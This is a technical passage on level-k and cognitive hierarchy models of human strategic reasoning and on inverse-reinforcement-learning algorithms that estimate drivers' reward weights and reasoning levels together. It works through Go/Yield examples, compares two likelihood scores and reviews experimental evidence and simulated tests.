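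The low value comes partly from the model. The original cognitive hierarchy has no noise above level 0, so every choice that no higher level would make counts as evidence for level 0. When the model allows mistakes at higher levels, the estimate of τ rises to 1.12. The table shows the populations these estimates imply.

| Estimate | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
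| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 0.73 | 48% | 35% | 13% | 4% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.12 | 33% | 37% | 20% | 10% |
| Quantal level-k | 32% | 42% | 26% | not in the model |

For a reward learner, the third row is a more defensible prior than the first, though it describes people choosing from small payoff tables rather than driving. The level-0 column matters most. If a level-0 player chooses uniformly at random, their choices don't depend on the rewards, so the learner can't infer what they want. If a third of drivers were like this and the learner allowed only levels 1 and 2, it would have to attribute their behaviour to noise or unusual reward weights.

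### Which model predicts people best

The ten data sets contain 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model on about nine tenths of the games and scored it by how much probability it gave to people's choices in the rest. They rotated which games were held out and repeated the procedure ten times.

In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that no Nash equilibrium includes, so Nash equilibrium alone would give the data a probability of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore mixed in some random play and fitted the amount to the data. The best-fitting share of random play was well over half, and the resulting model still predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the data sets.

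Neither quantal response nor limited depth was enough alone. Quantal response equilibrium did better than the plain level-k and cognitive hierarchy models on some data sets and worse on others, including the pooled data. Stahl and Wilson's quantal level-k, which has both features, was the best of the established models on the pooled data. Wright and Leyton-Brown then varied its assumptions and found models that did better. The scores below are exponents of ten, so a score of 90 means the model made the held-out choices 10⁹⁰ times as probable as random guessing did.

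| Model | Parameters | Score on pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k with levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 |
| Cognitive hierarchy without noise | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k with levels 0 to 2 | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy with Poisson levels | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k with levels 0 to 3 and free beliefs about others' noise | 7 | 113.5 |

The seven-parameter model scored highest, but its results varied much more between rounds. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy instead.

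The comparison gives some guidance on how to set up the levels in a reward learner. Level 2 is clearly needed, level 3 helps somewhat, and going from three levels to seven adds at most one point. The score also depends on what agents believe about each other's levels. When agents at all levels have the same rationality coefficient and know this, a model with levels 0 to 3 scores 110.4 if agents respond to a mixture of lower levels and 107.1 if they respond only to the level below.

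The fitted quantal level-k model provides similar evidence. Its level-2 players act as if level-1 players had a coefficient of 0.05, although the estimate for level 1 is 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that the lower value lets the model approximate a belief that others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1. If a learner assumes strict level-k beliefs, the same mismatch may distort its estimates of noise or reward.

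These ratios are so large because each covers about 1,400 choices. Per choice, the noiseless cognitive hierarchy gives people's actions about 1.16 times the probability that random guessing would, on a geometric average, and the best model gives them about 1.21 times. Thousands of choices can be enough to tell such models apart, but a recording of a handful of decisions is usually too short. It therefore makes sense to choose the form of the model using a large dataset first, and then estimate each person's level within that model.

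Fit on the training data also poorly predicts fit on held-out games. The ranking of models by training fit matched their ranking on held-out games only 45% of the time. One model with reasoning levels up to 4 ranked fifth on the training data and fourteenth on held-out games.

### What the result owes to level 0

The large level-0 share could mean that many people do not think strategically, or that models built on a uniform level 0 describe strategic people badly. Wright and Leyton-Brown take the first explanation seriously because the share stays high even in models that have a separate source of error.

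The plain level-k model gives an estimate of 18% for the level-0 share, with a 95% interval from 1% to 42%. The interval is wide because the model's random errors look just like random level-0 play.

People who do not reason about others may still prefer some actions to others, such as those that avoid the worst possible outcome. Wright and Leyton-Brown say that their later models, which use richer descriptions of level 0, predict significantly better. They established their ranking with a level 0 that chooses uniformly at random, so it may not carry over to driving models whose level-0 driver treats other cars as obstacles.

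A newer experiment raises doubts about how well hierarchies fitted to some games predict play in others. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, generated 883,320 new variations on the 11–20 game, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Some variations were cooperative and others purely competitive.

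Manning and Horton built agents on the language model GPT-4o, instructed them to reason to different depths, and tuned them on fewer than 200 human choices from the original game. They then compared these agents with several other predictors. On average, the agents gave people's actions 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The hierarchy therefore seems to have done no better than equilibrium, unlike in the older data. The idea of different depths was still useful, but the agents could also draw on other things the language model had learned about how people behave.

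### Whether a person keeps the same level

The studies so far mainly describe populations. But a learner that estimates a driver's level at one junction and uses it at the next also needs that level to be a stable trait of the driver.

Georganas and colleagues tested this with four new "undercutting" games, presented as payoff tables, and six guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford used. Each person played every game against three opponents: someone chosen at random, the person with the highest score on a set of reasoning quizzes, and the person with the lowest.

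Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games and not stable at all across the guessing games. A person's level in one family of games did not correlate with their level in the other. Knowing that Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in one family also did not help predict which of them would do so in the other. This rules out the weaker assumption that people's levels shift between situations while their order stays the same.

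The quizzes also generally failed to predict levels. In the guessing games, changing the payoffs so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did had little effect, and very few people made that choice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these people were computing best responses at all. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb and that the situation determines which one they use.

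Training may affect how people reason in these experiments. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave long instructions and made people pass a test on finding best responses. Georganas and colleagues gave shorter instructions and no such test, and far fewer of their participants made choices that matched a level exactly.

Earlier evidence supported stable levels more strongly, but it came from games that resembled each other. In a study by Chong and colleagues with 22 games, a person's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half. Stahl and Wilson classified 35 of their 48 subjects as stable, but they required only a 15% probability that a subject had the same type in the held-out games. In a study by Chen and colleagues, only 8 of 17 people kept the same classification in at least 95% of the samples redrawn from their own choices.

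A learner can reasonably pool several merges by the same driver to estimate one level if the merges are alike. These results don't support using that level to predict the driver's behaviour at a roundabout. Fitting a new level for each demonstration avoids assuming that the level stays the same, but leaves less data for each estimate. A compromise is to treat a person's levels in different situations as related but not necessarily equal, and to learn from the data how closely they are related.

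### Depth that depends on stakes and opponents

Levels might also vary predictably. In Alaoui and Penta's 2016 model of endogenous depth of reasoning, a player works out another step only if the expected benefit is worth the mental effort, so higher stakes can lead to deeper reasoning.

The model also separates how far a player has reasoned from the level they act at. Someone who has worked through four steps but believes the opponent chooses at random should act like level 1. Alaoui and Penta tested both parts of the model with a version of the 11–20 game. People tended to ask for lower amounts, which take more steps to reach, when the bonus was larger and when they had reason to think their opponents were more sophisticated.

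Georganas and colleagues also found that some people changed their choices when they faced the opponent with the highest quiz score. Neither a person's own quiz score nor their estimated level predicted who would do this, so an observer could not tell in advance whose level depended on the opponent.

If depth responds to incentives, a learner cannot treat a person's level and reward as independent. When two drivers differ only in how heavily they weigh danger, the one who weighs it more gains more from predicting the other car, and so may reason further. A learner whose prior gives both drivers the same distribution of levels could attribute the whole difference in their behaviour to reward weights, when part of it comes from deeper reasoning.

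Because people's level of reasoning depends on their opponent, it is questionable to assume even a single level per demonstration. Within a few seconds, a driver on a busy ramp may act at level 1 towards a learner's car and at level 2 towards a taxi. The observer would then need a level for each pair of drivers, not just for each driver.

### Conventions that look like depth

People can also behave as if they had reasoned many steps when they are only following a rule they were taught. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, study this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play cards in the right order.

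For every card played, Fukushima and Puphal compute the probability that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They subtract the actual failure rate and call the difference the convention gap. A large gap suggests that players are inferring more from hints than their literal content, although a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce one.

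One study compared 425 human games with those of a ladder of artificial agents. Level-1 agents learn to take past actions literally, and each later level learns with beliefs based on the level before it. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. For humans it was 26.2, higher than at any level on the ladder.

If this reflected depth of reasoning, it would put people beyond level 5, whereas experiments usually find one to three steps. But the human advantage was concentrated in a few rare situations. The clearest example is a move that players call a finesse, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. People sometimes played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% probability of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The agents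 hardly ever made this play.

The players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Even pairs of near-strangers had a gap of 22.1 points, which suggests that they already knew the conventions. In the common situations where humans and agents shared a convention, the agents' gap mostly levelled off by level 2 or 3, and the humans' gap was about the same size.

Fukushima and Puphal also tried to describe the human results as a Poisson mixture of the five agent levels, using a method they had fixed in advance. In all 2,000 resamples of the data, the estimate of τ reached 8, the upper limit they had allowed. Adding a constant bonus for the situations where humans did better than every level greatly improved the fit, but τ still could not be determined. The result shows that a model's estimated depth parameter can go to an extreme when none of its levels includes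 the behaviour that people have learned. It does not measure how many steps of reasoning people take, because the agents' levels are not cognitive hierarchy levels in the strict sense.

The same could happen on the road. Suppose drivers in one town flash their headlights to let others in. A driver who sees the flash and pulls into a small gap doesn't need to reason step by step about the other driver's intentions. An observer whose model leaves out the signal has to explain the confident merge by assuming that the driver reasons at a different level or cares less about safety.

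## Estimating rewards with the reasoning level as a hidden variable

Once an observer has chosen a level-0 policy and a set of possible levels, they can estimate both the levels and the reward weights from the same demonstrations. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka published two algorithms for this, called here the room-crossing algorithm and the driving algorithm. The first comes from their work on two people crossing a room to different exits, and the second from their work on drivers at a merge.

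Estimating either the reward weights or the reasoning levels would be easy if the other were known. The observer could use Bayes' rule to get the probability of each level from known weights, or fit the weights by maximum likelihood, as in maximum-entropy IRL, if the levels were known. The algorithms start from a guess at the weights, then repeatedly compute how an agent at each level would act under the current weights, work out how probable each level is in each demonstration, score how well the weights explain the data, and change the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score. The algorithms differ mainly in the score they use, which can change the weights they estimate.

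### Policies and level probabilities

The cycle begins with the recursion described earlier, which gives every agent a policy at each level. In the room-crossing work, Tian and colleagues stop the recursion at level 2. These policies hold only for the current weights, so the algorithm must recompute them all whenever the weights change.

The next task is to find the posterior over levels. Before seeing any action in a demonstration, both algorithms give every level the same probability. After each action they update the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

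P(k | ξₜ, θ) = πᵢᵏ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) · P(k | ξₜ₋₁, θ) / Σ πᵢʰ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) · P(h | ξₜ₋₁, θ)

Here ξₜ is the demonstration through step t, aᵢₜ is agent i's action at that step, and the sum in the denominator runs over all levels h. Each agent has its own posterior because, given their levels, agents choose independently in each state.

In the Go/Yield game with p = 2, c = 1, λ = 2 and a level 0 that chooses uniformly, a level-1 driver yields with probability 0.27 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.60. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be at either level, meets the same situation three times and yields each time.

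| Yields so far | Probability of level 2 | Probability that the next choice is Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The posterior over levels depends on the reward weights as well as the behaviour. If the penalty for a collision were 3 instead of 1, a level-1 driver would yield 73% of the time and a level-2 driver only 21% of the time. After a single Yield, the probability of level 1 would then be 0.77. An observer therefore can't infer the levels first and fit the rewards afterwards.

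### Two scores for the same weights

The room-crossing algorithm scores the weights by how well they predict each action from the ones before it. For one agent and one demonstration, the score is

L(θ) = Σₜ log [ Σₖ πᵢᵏ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) · P(k | ξₜ₋₁, θ) ]

The inner sum is the predicted probability of the action, averaged over the levels and weighted by their current probabilities. In the example, these predictions are the first three entries in the table's last column. Their product is 0.115, and its logarithm is −2.16.

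Tian and colleagues call this an approximation, because they began by treating each agent's level as one more parameter to optimise. That would mean searching over whole-number levels and continuous weights together, which they regard as infeasible. But as the likelihood of a model in which each level is equally likely at the start of a demonstration, L is exact. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying the predictions for successive actions gives the probability of the whole sequence:

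L(θ) = log Σₖ P(k) · P(ξ | k, θ)

where P(k) is the prior probability of level k and P(ξ | k, θ) is the product of a level-k agent's probabilities for all the actions the agent took. In the example this is the average of 0.27³ and 0.60³, which is again 0.115. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, because the sum removes the hidden variable.

In the driving algorithm, Tian and colleagues take the logarithm before averaging and use the posterior from the end of the demonstration:

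J(θ) = Σₖ P(k | ξ, θ) · log P(ξ | k, θ)

After three Yields, level 1 has a posterior probability of 0.08 and a log-likelihood of −3.94, while level 2 has 0.92 and −1.56. The average log-likelihood, weighted by these probabilities, is −1.76, compared with −2.16 for the exact score. J is also described as an approximation to the log-likelihood, and that description fits here.

The gap between J and L is not constant, so the weights that maximise one may not maximise the other. The effect of the gap is easiest to follow once the gradient is written out.

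### Differentiating through the levels

To improve the weights, the algorithm needs to know how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the recorded actions. For a quantal response, the derivative of the policy is

∂πᵢᵏ(a | s)/∂θ = λ · πᵢᵏ(a | s) · [ ∂Qᵢᵏ(s, a)/∂θ − Σ πᵢᵏ(a′ | s) · ∂Qᵢᵏ(s, a′)/∂θ ]

An action becomes more likely if changing the weights raises its value more than it raises the average value of the agent's actions.

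The value of an action changes for two reasons. The agent's own rewards change, and so does the behaviour it expects from the opponent:

∂Qᵢᵏ(s, aᵢ)/∂θ = Σ { πⱼᵏ⁻¹(aⱼ | s) · [ ∂Rᵢ/∂θ + γ · ∂Vᵢᵏ(s′)/∂θ ] + ∂πⱼᵏ⁻¹(aⱼ | s)/∂θ · [ Rᵢ + γ · Vᵢᵏ(s′) ] }

The sum runs over the opponent's actions aⱼ. The derivative of the opponent's policy has already been computed at the level below, so the algorithm can work upwards from level 0, as it did for the policies. Within a level, the derivative at one state depends on the derivative at the next, and the algorithm finds them all by repeated sweeps, as in value iteration.

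When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂Rᵢ/∂θ for the agent's own weights is the list of features. If the opponent's behaviour didn't depend on anyone's rewards, the derivative of Q would be the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to collect. Maximum-entropy IRL matches much the same totals. The derivative has an extra term in a game because the opponent's policy can depend on the rewards.

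The Go/Yield game shows how large this term can be. Suppose both drivers have the same collision cost, c = 1, and c rises slightly. A level-1 driver expects the other to go half the time whatever the costs are, so the value of going falls by 0.50 per unit of c. A level-2 driver expects the other to go 73% of the time, so the direct effect is a fall of 0.73. But a higher c also makes the level-1 opponent less likely to go, which adds 0.59 and leaves a net fall of only 0.14. The probability of going falls by 0.20 per unit of c at level 1 and by 0.07 at level 2.

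If the two drivers have separate weights, the 0.59 belongs to the other driver's collision penalty. A level-2 driver's actions are then evidence about what both drivers want. Both algorithms fit the weights of all agents together because fitting each agent separately would discard this evidence.

### A smooth stand-in for the maximum

One obstacle remains in the recursion. The value of a state is the value of its best action, and a maximum has no derivative at points where two actions tie. Both algorithms replace it with

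Vᵢᵏ(s) ≈ ( Σ Qᵢᵏ(s, a)^κ )^(1/κ)

which requires positive values and approaches the true maximum as κ grows. Tian and colleagues use κ = 100 for the room-crossing task. The derivative of the state's value is then a weighted sum of the derivatives for the separate actions, in which action a has the weight (Q(s, a)/V(s))^(κ−1).

For example, if three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 9, the formula gives 10.03 instead of 10. Their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0, so the derivative comes mostly from the best action and partly from the one that nearly ties with it.

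These weights add up to slightly more than one (1.016 with five equally good actions and κ = 100), and the excess builds up as the recursion passes from state to state. At a discount of 0.9 this matters little, but at 0.99 the discount times the sum of the weights exceeds one, and the sweeps may fail to converge unless κ is larger. The log-sum-exp formula from the soft Bellman equation avoids this because its weights are the agent's choice probabilities, which always add up to one. It also works with negative values.

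### Taking a step, and what it costs

For the exact score, the derivative simplifies to

∂L/∂θ = Σₖ P(k | ξ, θ) · ∂ log P(ξ | k, θ)/∂θ

The observer computes the derivatives with respect to the reward weights at each level, then averages them across levels using the final posterior. After three Yields, the derivative with respect to c is 2.19 at level 1 and 0.34 at level 2. The average is 0.50, close to the level 2 value because level 1 has little posterior probability. Since the average is positive, the observer should increase c.

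The room-crossing algorithm computes the same derivative, but less directly than the simpler formula, which needs the posterior but not its derivative. In their supplement, Tian and colleagues differentiate the prediction for each action in turn, which requires the derivatives of the policies and of the posterior after every step. They compute the posterior's derivative by differentiating Bayes' rule recursively from the start of the demonstration.

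The algorithm then multiplies the derivative by a small constant (0.0015 in the room-crossing experiment), adds the result to the weights, and repeats the cycle. This is gradient ascent, and it stops at a local maximum, where no small change to the weights improves the score, though better weights may exist elsewhere. The observer then assigns each agent in a demonstration the level with the highest final posterior probability.

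The computation grows in proportion to the number of levels, because each additional level requires solving one more planning problem per agent. The observer can sum over each agent's levels separately, because the agents choose independently given the state and their posteriors are independent too. With five agents and three levels, this takes 15 terms. Both papers write their scores as sums over every combination of the agents' levels, which would take 243 terms in this case and grow exponentially with the number of agents if computed directly.

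The number of agents is a much harder limit. Every planning problem covers the positions and speeds of everyone present, so a third car with 50 possible positions and 5 speeds would raise the merge's 250,000 states to 62.5 million. Each update must also consider every combination of the agents' actions. Derivatives multiply the computation further, because each value has one for each parameter. The driving task has three weights per car, which gives six derivatives per value. The room-crossing task has 25 reward values and one risk parameter per person, which gives 52.

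Tian and colleagues say that their approach extends to more than two agents, though they test it only on pairs. They list as a limitation that it handles only discrete states and actions, and suggest replacing the tables of values with neural networks trained by deep Q-learning, one level at a time. Training would then not have to visit every state, but each level's values would no longer be guaranteed to be accurate, and errors at one level would carry over into the next.

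### Why averaging log-likelihoods distorts the estimate

The relation between the two scores follows from Bayes' rule. For any level k,

log P(ξ | k, θ) = log P(ξ | θ) + log P(k | ξ, θ) − log P(k)

Averaging both sides over the posterior turns the left-hand side into J. The first term on the right does not depend on k and is simply L. The second becomes minus the entropy of the posterior, H, which measures how uncertain the observer is about the level. With m equally likely levels, the third term becomes log m. So

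J(θ) = L(θ) + log m − H(θ)

After three Yields, L is −2.16, log 2 is 0.69 and H is 0.29, which gives −1.76 as before. With several agents, the right-hand side has a log m term and an entropy term for each one.

Maximising J therefore means both maximising the likelihood and minimising uncertainty about the levels. The data do not justify the second aim. If two sets of weights explain the behaviour equally well, J is higher for the set under which behaviour differs more between levels, because the posterior is then more certain. If the prior is not uniform, the added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, which measures how much the behaviour has changed the observer's beliefs about the levels. This term is never negative, so J is never below L.

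The driving algorithm closely resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden variables. That method alternates between computing the posterior over the hidden variable under the current parameters and looking for parameters that raise the average log-likelihood while that posterior is held fixed. Here, it would use the same formula as J, and the likelihood would never fall from one round to the next.

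The guarantee depends on holding the posterior fixed. Expectation-maximisation works with a lower bound on L. This bound equals the average log-likelihood minus the divergence between the prior and the posterior in use. While the posterior is fixed, the divergence is constant, so leaving it out does not change which weights maximise the bound. In the driving algorithm, Tian and colleagues let the posterior change with the weights and differentiate it too. The divergence then varies, and leaving it out gives an upper bound on L instead of a lower one.

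A single step shows the effect. After three Yields, the exact score has a derivative of 0.50 with respect to c. Raising c would make level 1 a better explanation of the Yields, and so make the observer less sure of level 2. J penalises this, which reduces the derivative by 0.34 to 0.16. Under J, the same evidence therefore moves the weight in the same direction, but by less than a third as much.

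With many drivers, the distortion can lead to quite different weights. Suppose half of all drivers are level 1 and half level 2, with p = 2, c = 1 and λ = 2 as before, and each demonstration contains three choices by one driver. An observer has unlimited demonstrations and knows everything except c and each driver's level. The table gives the average score per demonstration at the true value of c and at the value that maximises J.

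| Cost of collision c | Level 1 goes | Level 2 goes | Exact score L | Averaged score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.73 | 0.40 | −2.04 | −1.89 |
| 3.2 | 0.23 | 0.83 | −2.11 | −1.78 |

The exact score is highest at the true cost. J is highest at about 3.2, because the two levels are easier to tell apart there. Using J, the observer would conclude that drivers fear collisions three times as much as they do, and would also get their levels wrong. A driver who goes all three times has an 86% probability of being level 1 under the true cost, but a 98% probability of being level 2 under the fitted cost.

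This example is deliberately difficult, since three choices give little evidence of a driver's level. The added term is at most log m for each agent in a demonstration, which is 0.69 for two levels and 1.10 for three. Differences in L keep growing as demonstrations get longer, provided the additional choices are informative and no other weights predict the same behaviour. So the bias should be most serious for short encounters. A five-second merge sampled every half-second contains only ten actions per driver, many of which would be the same at any level. Neither paper compares the scores on the same data, so the effect of the choice on their results is unknown.

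A simple fix is for the driving algorithm to treat the posterior as a constant when differentiating. Each step would then follow the exact derivative of L, and the observer would no longer need to compute how the posterior changes.

### People who distort risk

The room-crossing algorithm also allows for people who do not weigh uncertain outcomes by their true probabilities. It uses cumulative prospect theory, a model of decisions under risk that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

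Tian and colleagues set the reference point at zero and keep all rewards positive, so that every outcome is a gain. An outcome worth x then has the utility x^α, with α between 0 and 1, so additional reward matters less the more there already is. If the better of two outcomes has probability q, the person gives it the decision weight

w(q) = q^φ / ( q^φ + (1 − q)^φ )^(1/φ)

and gives the rest to the worse outcome. At φ = 1 the weight equals the probability. In their simulations φ is 0.5, so that a 90% chance of the better outcome counts as 59%, an even chance as 35%, and a 10% chance as 20%.

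In a Markov game the agent applies this distortion at every step, to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing:

V(s) = max over aᵢ of Σ ρ(aⱼ) · [ R(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + γ · V(s′) ]^α

where ρ(aⱼ) is the decision weight of the opponent's action. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a systematic review, describes this as a nested formulation, since each value contains the already distorted value of the next state. The recursion over levels stays the same. The algorithm learns φ for each person together with the reward weights, which adds a term to the gradient for the change in the decision weights, but it takes α as given.

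Distorting risk affects level-1 and level-2 agents differently. In the room-crossing task, a level-1 agent thinks the other person will probably give way. It underweights this large probability and becomes more careful, and in Tian and colleagues' simulations pairs of level-1 agents more often reached their exits without a collision or deadlock. A level-2 agent thinks the other person is unlikely to give way. It overweights this small probability and becomes bolder, and pairs of level-2 agents and mixed pairs succeeded less often.

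Raising values to the power α could stop value iteration from shrinking the error at each sweep, because x^α is very steep near zero. At α = 0.7 and x = 0.01, for instance, a small error in x produces an error nearly three times as large in x^0.7. When x is at least 1, the slope is at most α, so errors cannot grow.

Tian and colleagues prove that value iteration converges if every one-step reward is at least 1. The decision weights add up to no more than one, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce it by at least a factor of 100. The proof extends from level 1 upwards because each level faces a fixed opponent.

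Convergence is harder to prove without a hierarchy of reasoning levels. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) studies an equilibrium between two players who are risk-averse and choose noisily. Neither player's policy is known in advance, so each sweep must update both players' values together and solve a small game in every state. The paper shows that the errors shrink under certain conditions. These conditions must restrict how the players affect each other as well as how each one plans.

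For the derivatives, Tian and colleagues give a stricter condition, in which R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards:

α · γ · R_max / R_min^(2−α) < 1

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With α = 0.7, γ = 0.9 and a smallest reward of 1, it would require the largest reward to be below 1.59, a severe restriction in a task where a collision should be far worse than a short delay. But the weights from the smooth maximum add up to at most 1.016 for five actions, so with rewards of at least 1, each sweep multiplies the error in the derivatives by at most 1.016 · α · γ. This bound is 0.64 here, whatever the largest reward is.

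Within one cycle, all these guarantees ensure that the observer gets the right policies and derivatives for the current weights. They don't ensure that gradient ascent ends at the true weights, or even at the best-fitting ones.

### What both algorithms assume

The update rule multiplies the evidence from all of an agent's actions, which is correct only if the agent stays at one level throughout the demonstration. Suppose a driver in the Go/Yield game acts at level 1 and goes twice, then switches to level 2 and yields twice. The posterior for level 2 ends at 0.60, which is wrong for both halves. Tian and colleagues saw signs of such changes in their traffic recordings, where drivers at the start of some merges seemed to compete briefly for the higher level to dominate the encounter. An observer could allow for this by letting the level change between steps with a small probability, but would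 then have another parameter to estimate.

The weights stay the same across all demonstrations, while the levels can vary from one to the next. The driving algorithm learns one set of weights for the merging cars and another for the cars already in the lane, although each recording may show different people. If some drivers are more cautious than others, the algorithm can represent this only as a difference in level or as noise.

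Both algorithms also take the level-0 policy as known. The observer needs its derivative with respect to the weights too, because the gradient recursion starts there. This derivative is zero if level 0 chooses uniformly, but the level-0 agents in both tasks respond to their immediate reward, so their behaviour changes with the weights. A mistake about level 0 therefore distorts both the policies and the gradients at higher levels.

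When the algorithm computes what a level-2 driver expects, it uses its own current estimate of the other driver's weights, which assumes that agents know each other's rewards. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) drops this assumption and treats each agent's estimate of the other's rewards as another unknown.

Neither algorithm learns the rationality coefficient. Tian and colleagues set it to 1 in the room-crossing work and say that this loses no generality. That is true for agents who maximise expected reward, because doubling the coefficient has the same effect as doubling all rewards. It isn't true for agents with the utility x^α, because doubling the rewards doesn't double the nested values, so rescaling the rewards can't compensate for a wrong coefficient. The driving algorithm allows a different coefficient for each agent.

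The uniform prior over levels is the easiest assumption to change. In the quantal cognitive hierarchy that Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted to laboratory games, 37% of people are at level 1 and 20% are at level 2. If the driver who yielded three times came from such a population and had to be at one of these two levels, the probability of level 2 would start at 0.35 instead of 0.50. It would rise to 0.54 after one Yield and 0.85 after three, compared with 0.69 and 0.92 under the uniform prior.

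Both algorithms return to the uniform prior over levels at the start of every demonstration, so they don't use what earlier demonstrations showed about how common each level is. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a prior that could carry this information over. Levels follow a Poisson distribution whose uncertain mean follows a Gamma distribution. An observer could update its estimate of the mean after each demonstration, and so learn how deeply a population reasons while learning what its members want.

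The strict level-k beliefs can be replaced too. Tian and colleagues point out that their convergence results also hold for other models that build policies level by level, including the quantal cognitive hierarchy. The observer would replace the policy one level down in the recursion with a weighted mixture of all lower-level policies, and use the same mixture of their derivatives in the gradient. They leave this extension to future work, although mixed beliefs predicted people better than strict level-k beliefs in the laboratory games.

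## Tests on simulated agents and on driving data

The two 2021 papers that introduced these algorithms provide the first evidence on whether they work. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka ran the room-crossing algorithm on simulated agents. They had set the agents' rewards and levels themselves, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. They ran the driving algorithm on simulated agents and on recordings of real drivers. Nobody knows the real drivers' true rewards or levels, so with the recordings they could only check how well the fitted model reproduced the drivers' behaviour.

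### Two simulated people crossing a room

In the room-crossing test, Tian and colleagues gave the algorithm 100 demonstrations by a pair of simulated agents. The agents followed the same model that the algorithm fits, including its distortion of probabilities.

The algorithm identified the level correctly in 86% of the demonstrations for one agent and 92% for the other. Guessing between the two possible levels, 1 and 2, would be right about half the time if both were equally common. The algorithm made at most 22 errors in total, so it got both agents right in at least 78 of the 100 demonstrations. However, the levels are fairly easy to tell apart in this task, because level-1 agents push ahead while level-2 agents hold back.

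Tian and colleagues judged the reward estimates by their Pearson correlation with the true rewards, which is 1 when the estimates rise in exact proportion to changes in the true rewards and 0 when there is no linear relation. The algorithm's correlation averaged 0.88 over the two agents, compared with 0.54 for a baseline. Squaring these correlations shows that the algorithm's estimates account for roughly 77% of the variation in the true rewards, and the baseline's for roughly 29%.

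The baseline makes two assumptions that were false for these agents. It assigns leader and follower roles in advance, and according to Tian and colleagues' abstract it is risk-neutral, so it assumes people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. The gap between 0.88 and 0.54 therefore combines the benefits of inferring levels and modelling attitudes to risk, and this comparison can't separate them.

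For the baseline, Tian and colleagues also report a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards, of 0.529 for one agent and 0.471 for the other. These average 0.500, but the table lists the average as 0.371, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The Pearson comparison does not depend on them.

### Pac-Man and a simulated merge

Tian and colleagues built two simulated tests for the driving algorithm. One is a version of Pac-Man in which Pac-Man tries to eat all the dots in a maze as fast as possible and a ghost tries to stop him. Each can move in four directions or stay put. Pac-Man's reward depends on his distance from the ghost, how close the nearest dot is, and how many dots are left. The ghost's reward depends on three similar features, adapted to its opposite aims.

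The agents in this test have opposed interests, but their features don't quite fit Tian and colleagues' description of it as a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Here, Pac-Man's safety grows exponentially with distance while the ghost's corresponding feature is one divided by distance, so the two rewards cannot cancel out in every state.

The other test is a merge on a two-lane road, where the drivers' interests partly agree because neither wants to crash. The car in the lower lane has to move into the upper lane, which another car occupies. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of three features:

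- **Progress** is (v/v_max)² plus the square of the fraction of the lane change completed, where v is the car's speed and v_max is the highest speed allowed.
- **Comfort** is (a/a_max)², where a is the acceleration and a_max its maximum. As printed, this grows as the driving gets rougher, so a driver who likes a smooth ride would need a negative weight on it.
- **Safety** is the sum over obstacles of (min(d, d_safe)/d_safe)², where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_safe is a fixed safe distance. A car at half the safe distance scores 0.25, and any distance beyond the safe one scores 1.

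For each test, Tian and colleagues tuned the reward weights by hand until the agents behaved reasonably, then generated 30 demonstration interactions with random starting positions and random reasoning levels. As the algorithm learned, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations approached its value under the true model. In both tests, the learned weights also had strong Pearson and rank correlations with the true weights.

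A strong correlation is weaker evidence here than in the room-crossing task, because each agent has only 3 weights instead of 25 reward values. Three weights drawn at random from a normal distribution would have a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with the true ones about one time in seven, and would be in the right order one time in six. Adding the same constant to all the weights also leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged. Estimates of 11, 12 and 13 correlate perfectly with true weights of 1, 2 and 3, even though the true weights make the last feature three times as important as the first and the estimates make the two almost equally important.

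The close match in likelihood also doesn't prove that the weights are accurate. In the earlier Go/Yield example, the driving algorithm's score was slightly better at the wrong collision cost than at the true one.

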